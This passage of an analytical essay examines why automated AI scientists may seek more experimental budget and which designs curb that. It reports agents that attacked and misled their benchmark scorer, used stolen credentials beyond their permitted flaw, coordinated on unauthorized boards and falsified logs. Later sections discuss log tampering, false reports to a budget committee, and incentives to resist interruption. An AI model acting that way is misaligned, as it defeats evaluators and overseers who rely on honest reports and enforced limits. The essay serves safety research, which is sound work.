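These agents ran experiments and shared the results in order to pass the benchmark's tasks. An experimenter scored on information gain about the original question would have had a different incentive, because showing that a task is impossible would count as a result, whereas it doesn't earn a pass on the benchmark. If 35% of tasks are impossible, finding out whether a particular task can be solved yields 0.93 bits. An experimenter would have the same reason as these agents to study and mislead its scorer only if its reward came from a program that reads its log.

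OpenAI gave the agents different budgets, and some agents ran for days. The agents took these budgets into account when planning. One that had used up much of its budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. Others recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but might help the group learn about the scorer. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after reasoning that its chance of a passing score might already be close to zero.

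These agents meet the model condition because they represented their remaining budgets and compared actions accordingly. But in these cases they gave up their own running time to get information. One would expect this of agents that valued the group's success as well as their own, since the other agents would receive the results after these had stopped. Agents that valued their own survival above all else would have refused. Another agent abandoned a risky test after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task.

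This is the best-documented example of instrumental reasoning among these cases, because the agents wrote down how the attack might help them. Unclear instructions explain little of their behavior. The instructions named the only flaw each agent was allowed to use, and in the transcripts that investigators checked for this, agents often acknowledged that they were acting outside the task. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen credentials. It is not entirely clear whose instructions the agents thought they were following, because they also received assignments from one another and may have treated these as legitimate.

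The agents' false belief about the scorer made the attack seem useful, but it does not explain why they broke rules they understood. If they had known the truth, they might just have cheated in a simpler way.

Rewards for completing tasks could explain why the agents kept working on impossible ones. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had encouraged them to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training as early as May, so training might have rewarded that behavior before the incident. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

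The figures on motives are provisional. The investigators relied heavily on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The analysis agents made several errors, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications, which agents had made while testing ways to mislead the scorer.

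According to The Decoder, METR says a fuller inquiry would need to establish the conditions of an incident and how the agents' reasoning developed, and then try to trace the behavior to particular reinforcement-learning runs. METR says this could take weeks or months.

Investigators could also repeat the evaluation but give the agents only solvable tasks, tell them exactly how the scorer works, or award full marks for a correct report that a task is impossible. If agents stopped attacking the scorer when such a report earned full marks, their behavior would depend on the reward available in that evaluation. If they continued, a habit from training would be a more likely explanation. These tests would need access to an internal OpenAI research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers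 couldn't either.

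## Designs that weaken the incentive and what they cost

An automated scientist has no incentive to change its budget if any of the five conditions fails. Removing the value condition would mean building a system that gains nothing from further experiments, so designers have to target the horizon, price, model or access condition instead. Each of these remedies limits the science the system can do, and each can fail in a different way.

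### Short horizons and fixed episodes

One-step selection removes the horizon condition completely, but it also rules out useful preparation, such as cleaning a faulty reader. Fixed episodes rule out less preparation because the system still plans as far as the end of the episode. Its objective excludes everything after that.

How much information is lost by dividing work into episodes depends on how long preparation takes to become worthwhile. If the robot with eight candidate compounds and the faulty reader plans four turns together, it cleans the reader first and gains all 3 bits. If the laboratory splits the turns into two episodes of two, the robot spends the first episode on two faulty tests, which yield 1.06 bits, because cleaning and one good test would yield only 1. It cleans the reader in the second episode, since two more faulty tests would now yield slightly less than 1 bit. It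 finishes with 2.06 bits, almost a third less than if it had planned all four turns together.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence. BoMAI acts in fixed episodes and chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. It runs on a computer in a sealed room and prints text for a human operator, who types back replies and rewards. Nothing can leave the room until the operator opens the door, which ends the episode. The agent has therefore collected all the reward it is maximizing before any plan could affect the outside world. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, since any power the agent would seek lies inside the room.

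BoMAI leaves exploration to a person. Before each episode, it calculates how much it would expect to learn, about the world and about a human mentor's behavior, if the mentor chose the actions. The mentor then takes over for the whole episode with probability

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. Information gain thus determines how often a person explores, but the agent never chooses an action in order to increase it.

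Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this exploration falls toward zero. Episode $i$ yields on average at least $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i \ge p_i^2/\eta$ bits, and the total across episodes can't exceed the entropy of the prior. If the prior has 1,000 bits of entropy and $\eta$ is 0.1 per bit, the squares of the exploration probabilities sum to at most 100, averaged over the agent's own beliefs. The chance of exploring can therefore exceed 10% in at most 10,000 episodes on average.

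This design suits reasoning better than laboratory work. If the operator takes an experimental design out of the room and runs it, the result arrives after the rewards for that episode are final, so the agent can earn reward only for how good the design looked. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness counts only as far as the operator can recognize it. They regard this as a failure that people can correct by trial and error. The agent's exploratory episodes are also limited to what the mentor thinks of trying, though Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn far more from the results than a person would. They describe the algorithm as wholly impractical to compute because it has to simulate the entire world.

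BoMAI's episodic design limits its incentive to avoid interruption but does not remove it. If the operator opens the door early, BoMAI receives zero reward for every remaining step, so it has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the episode ends. This reason is stronger when more steps remain.

### Outer loops that select for later results

A short horizon in the objective does not guarantee short-sighted behavior after training, as David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They gave simple learners a choice, modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, between an action that gave more reward immediately and one that raised the reward on the next step. A learner that counts only immediate reward should always choose the first action. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs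 several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this loop, learners could end up choosing the action that raised later reward, because those that did scored higher when the loop compared them.

The same thing could happen in a laboratory whose staff extend a run whenever they see a striking picture. Suppose engineers train ten versions of a one-step selector, and one of them overrates the imaging test at the start of a run. It chooses that test even though the usual one is more informative, which is an error by its own objective. But the staff see the picture and give it a third slot, so it ends the run with more bits than the other versions. Engineers who keep the version with the highest total will keep this one. None of the ten versions plans ahead, but selecting them this way favors behavior that lengthens a run.

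Krueger, Maharaj and Leike propose rotating learners among environments, so that a learner does not inherit the effects of its own earlier actions. In the laboratory, the extra slot would then go to a different version. But a version that cleans its reader would also get no credit for good preparation, because another version would use the clean reader. Engineers could instead compare versions on runs of a fixed length, which preserves the credit for cleaning and removes the benefit of an extension.

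### Charging for experiments

A time penalty lets the planner keep counting later gains but lowers its score for the time it uses. Suppose the objective deducts a fixed number of bits for every test in the two-hypothesis example, where tests err one time in ten, and the planner may run as many as it likes. At 0.1 bits per test, it does best to continue until one hypothesis has two more results in its favor than the other, which takes 2.4 tests on average. At 0.3 bits, it stops after one test, 90% sure. At 0.6 bits, it runs no tests, because even the first yields only 0.531 bits.

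To bring the planner's demand for time into line with the laboratory's interests, the penalty for using a slot should equal the information that the next-best user would gain from it. If another group would gain 0.3 bits, a 0.3-bit penalty makes the planner give up the slot whenever its own test would gain less than that. The planner still has an incentive to get more time when its next test would gain more than 0.3 bits, but in those cases the laboratory should want it to have the time.

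This assumes that a bit is worth the same to both groups, which is rarely true. One bit can settle which of two dyes is brighter or which of two doses is lethal. Somebody has to decide how many bits about dyes are worth one bit about doses, because the formula for expected information gain doesn't determine that ratio.

A per-experiment penalty that works for one question can fail for another. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per experiment, a planner that estimates one unknown quantity in a smooth model stops after about 72 experiments, while one that estimates ten stops after about 720. An engineer who adds nine unneeded constants to a single target therefore multiplies the demand for laboratory time by ten at the same penalty.

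The planner's behavior also depends on what it is charged for. A charge per experiment encourages it to pack 96 compounds into a single experiment, while a charge per hour encourages it to run ten instruments for one hour rather than one instrument for ten hours. The planner also needs to be able to stop with the question unresolved, an option missing from the 2004 yeast robot's cost formula.

Penalizing tests also creates a new incentive to falsify the record of them. If the program deducts 0.1 bits for each test in a log file, a system that can edit the file gains 0.1 bits for every test it removes. The penalty works only if the laboratory also controls access to the file.

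### A model that contains only the sample

An engineer can count only information gain about a stated question and give the planner a model of only the sample and the instrument, so it cannot represent its budget. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar for AI systems that design experiments. They warn that such a system might tamper with the sources of its information gain, and suggest excluding tampering from the scope of the experiment and treating the AI's own computations as outside the world it models.

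The drawback is that the system can't detect problems its model leaves out. Suppose detergent left on the plate stops the enzyme, and none of the eight compounds does. The robot with the faulty reader tests three different halves of the set, sees the enzyme stop each time, and assigns a 73% probability to the hypothesis that the one compound included in all three tests is responsible. A control test with no compound would expose the mistake, but the robot scores that test at zero because every hypothesis in its model predicts the same result.

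Staff can schedule controls themselves, or the engineer can add contamination to the model so that controls have some value. Adding contamination brings the model closer to describing the laboratory. The most useful model of experimental error would include who washed the plates and how carefully, and a model that detailed might also predict when staff extend a run.

Systems that learn their own models are harder to restrict. Cohen and colleagues faced this problem with BoMAI, which learns its world model from experience. One model might treat the reward as whatever the operator gives, and another as whatever number the computer's memory holds. The two make the same predictions as long as nobody has altered the memory. An agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would later change the stored number.

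One remedy penalizes models by the memory they need during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is below 1. If $\beta$ is one half, needing 20 extra cells makes a model about a million times less likely at the start. Modeling the outside world during an episode should take more cells than modeling the room alone, so the penalty favors models in which outside events can't affect the current rewards.

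They prove that a severe enough penalty will probably eventually leave the agent with a model of this harmless kind. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. Their empirical support is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee also does not cover the agent's early episodes, when its model may still be wrong.

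This remedy is largely unavailable for a language agent. An engineer can leave the budget out of the agent's instructions, but the underlying model has already learned from human writing how laboratories allocate money and time.

### A separate body that grants budgets

A committee, or a scheduling program that the system can't edit, can set the number of experiments while the system chooses which ones to run. The system then can't get itself more experiments, as long as nothing it does affects that number. The committee or program can guarantee this by ignoring results, but it then wastes many of the experiments it allots.

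Suppose 100 projects each run two tests to decide between two hypotheses, each test has a 10% error rate, and the committee has 18 spare slots for a third test. A third test yields 0.120 bits on average, so assigning the slots at random yields about 2.2 bits in total. The first two results will conflict in about 18 projects, where a third test yields 0.531 bits. Giving the slots to those projects yields about 9.6 bits, more than four times as much.

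A system can influence a committee that responds to results, and the danger depends on what the committee responds to. If the committee grants a third test whenever the first two conflict, a system that runs ordinary tests expects to gain 0.838 bits. If the system instead tries to provoke a conflict by using a second test with a 20% error rate, its expected total falls to 0.756 bits. It therefore has no incentive to choose worse experiments, although it did when staff rewarded striking pictures.

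The system could still gain from false reporting. If the first two results agree, it can claim that they conflict and get a third test worth 0.03 bits. The committee can prevent this by reading the results from the instrument instead of from the system's summary. That is easy for a color change and much harder for a project in which only the system has analyzed the data. If the committee depends on the system to explain why a project deserves more time, the system regains some of the access the committee was supposed to remove.

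### Learning without resisting interruption

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is the best-known formal treatment of off switches for learning agents. They consider an operator who sometimes interrupts the agent by making it follow a different policy for a while. An agent that learns from these interruptions may come to avoid situations where they happen, or learn to prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions do not change the behavior it eventually learns.

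Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, is already safely interruptible. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, even if an operator forced a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a small modification fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also showed how to make an ideal agent safely interruptible in deterministic, computable environments.

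Part of this idea carries over to information gain. When an operator forces a robot to run a particular test, the robot can use Bayes's rule to update on the result as it would on any other, provided the operator's choice carries no hidden information about the answer. Interruptions therefore needn't distort its beliefs about the chemistry. An engineer can also have the planner value every plan as if the operator will never stop the robot. With three slots, testing first then scores higher than disabling the stop, so the robot tests first even if the operator stops every run.

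The planner loses a little information by ignoring the chance of being stopped, since it may spend the first turn cleaning a faulty reader when the risk of an early stop makes testing the better choice. The practical problems could be greater. For example, it might start a ten-hour reaction an hour before the staff close the building. It also has no incentive to keep the off switch working, so it might run a slightly more informative test that happens to cut power to the switch.

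The proof for Q-learning is harder to apply to information gain, because it assumes that the agent meets the same situations repeatedly, with rewards that stay the same on average. The information gained from a test shrinks as results come in, so the average reward for repeating it falls. If the robot's records count as part of its situation, no situation recurs until somebody restarts the question from scratch. A laboratory that gave the same learner thousands of similar questions might come close to meeting the assumption. The theorem offers little reassurance about a planner that already has a detailed model of its operator, because such a planner can work out the benefit of preventing a stop without learning it from interruptions.

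### The Scientist AI

In a 2025 paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose separating prediction from action altogether. Their "Scientist AI" has one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world. They keep the intelligence, try to eliminate the goals, and leave the system few ways to act beyond reporting probabilities.

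They argue that such a system could still direct experimental research. It would assign a probability to each competing theory and propose experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which is right. People would run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. Nobody could list every possible experiment, so they propose training a dedicated generator to suggest them, with another copy of the Scientist AI screening out dangerous or unethical suggestions.

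The paper suggests building parts of the system from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to a reward. If the reward were information gain, the network would propose a one-bit experiment twice as often as a half-bit one. Suppose there are 1,000 bench experiments worth half a bit each and one experiment worth a full bit that requires a new building. A maximizer would always propose the experiment that requires the building, but the network would propose it only about once in 500 times. Sampling doesn't replace a penalty on resource use, though, because if there were 10,000 variants of the expensive experiment, each worth one bit, the network would propose one of them about 95% of the time.

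Later documents from LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, describe a more detached system. The system described in *The Scientist AI*, a March 2026 overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, performs no experiments. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, it averages over them. According to the overview, it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and users cannot give it one.

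In the July safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep that position for the predictor and allow experiments elsewhere. They train the predictor towards the best probabilities that a fixed dataset supports, "and not to resolve uncertainty any further than that". Training may not reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This rule also covers choosing between saved versions of the network, so it excludes the kind of outer loop that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied. If people act on an answer and observe what happens, they may add the observation to a larger dataset for a later training run.

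The safety case puts any necessary action into separate, auditable code called scaffolding. This code may search databases or call other tools when doing so reduces the predictor's error on the current question. If a learned component chooses the tools, it should be judged by improved fit to the training target, not by its effect on the world. A laboratory experiment doesn't clearly meet this standard, because it is meant to settle a question the existing data leave open, while the training target is only the best answer those data support. The paper leaves the design of agents with tools to future work, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions as a current research direction.

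Someone could turn the predictor into an experimenter without waiting for that research. Suppose a user asks the predictor for the probabilities of theories A and B and gets 50% each, then asks how likely a certain test is to come out positive under each theory and gets 90% and 10%. A few lines of code can calculate from those answers that the test is expected to yield 0.531 bits of information, and can rank a thousand tests the same way. The predictor has no preference for any of them. If the code also sends the top test to a robot and feeds the result back to the predictor, the combined system is an automated scientist with one-step selection. A version that planned ahead could meet all five conditions.

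### Ranking experiments for people to run

A program that only ranks experiments keeps much of the benefit of information gain. If it scores each experiment separately, the scores don't count what a larger budget would make possible later. People also control access to resources. But even an accurate ranking by information gain can still put the most expensive or most intrusive experiment at the top, because the score doesn't account for cost or harm.

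Suppose a laboratory is initially undecided about whether a new compound damages the liver and wants to find out. The costs and error rates below are invented for illustration.

| Experiment | Error rate | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell test | 10% | 0.531 bits | 100 |
| Animal study | 5% | 0.714 bits | 10,000 |
| Trial in people | 1% | 0.919 bits | 1,000,000 |

Ranking by expected gain puts the human trial first, even though five cell tests with independent errors would yield more information, 0.957 bits, for a cost of 500. This happens because experiments are scored one at a time, which favors large experiments over series of small ones. Scoring whole series would correct the bias but would bring back lookahead planning, this time on paper and subject to a person's approval. Dividing gain by cost would put the single cell test first, even when the laboratory needs the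 certainty of a larger experiment. The most useful output is probably an unranked table with separate columns for costs and predicted harms.

The safety case offers only partial protection against a bad ranking. Its central theorem concerns predictors that would cause some specified harm despite a guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

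$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training scores, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how much training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. In their July paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that neither number can be computed directly in practice, but argue informally that both should be small.

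They list the accumulation of resources among the harms the theorem could cover. They argue that a predictor could cause this only through many coordinated misjudgments, which are rare by chance and which training does not reward. But a predictor that assigns 0.919 bits to the human trial is correct. If the laboratory follows the ranking and keeps expanding, it is acting on accurate predictions, so the theorem does not apply to that expansion.

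The guardrail may catch some of these cases. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount, compared with giving no answer. Smaller increases can get past it and accumulate, and Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable. For example, suppose a harm starts with a probability of one in 1,000, and fifty recommendations each raise its log-odds by 0.1. If the increases simply add up, the probability reaches about 13%, although no single recommendation would have triggered a guardrail set at 0.2. The guardrail also acts only on specified harms, which may not include wasted money.

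Having people run or approve every experiment limits speed as well. The yeast robot Adam could start 1,000 experiments in a day, and a scientist who took five minutes to review each one would need 83 hours. Staff would have to approve them in batches, which gives up some of the benefit of choosing each test based on the last result. In the drug-discovery searches of Jiang and colleagues, moving from single tests to batches of 100 cut the number of active compounds found by about a tenth. A laboratory might gladly accept that loss to have a person judge each batch, but the review is worth less if reviewers, short of time, approve whatever is at the top of the list.
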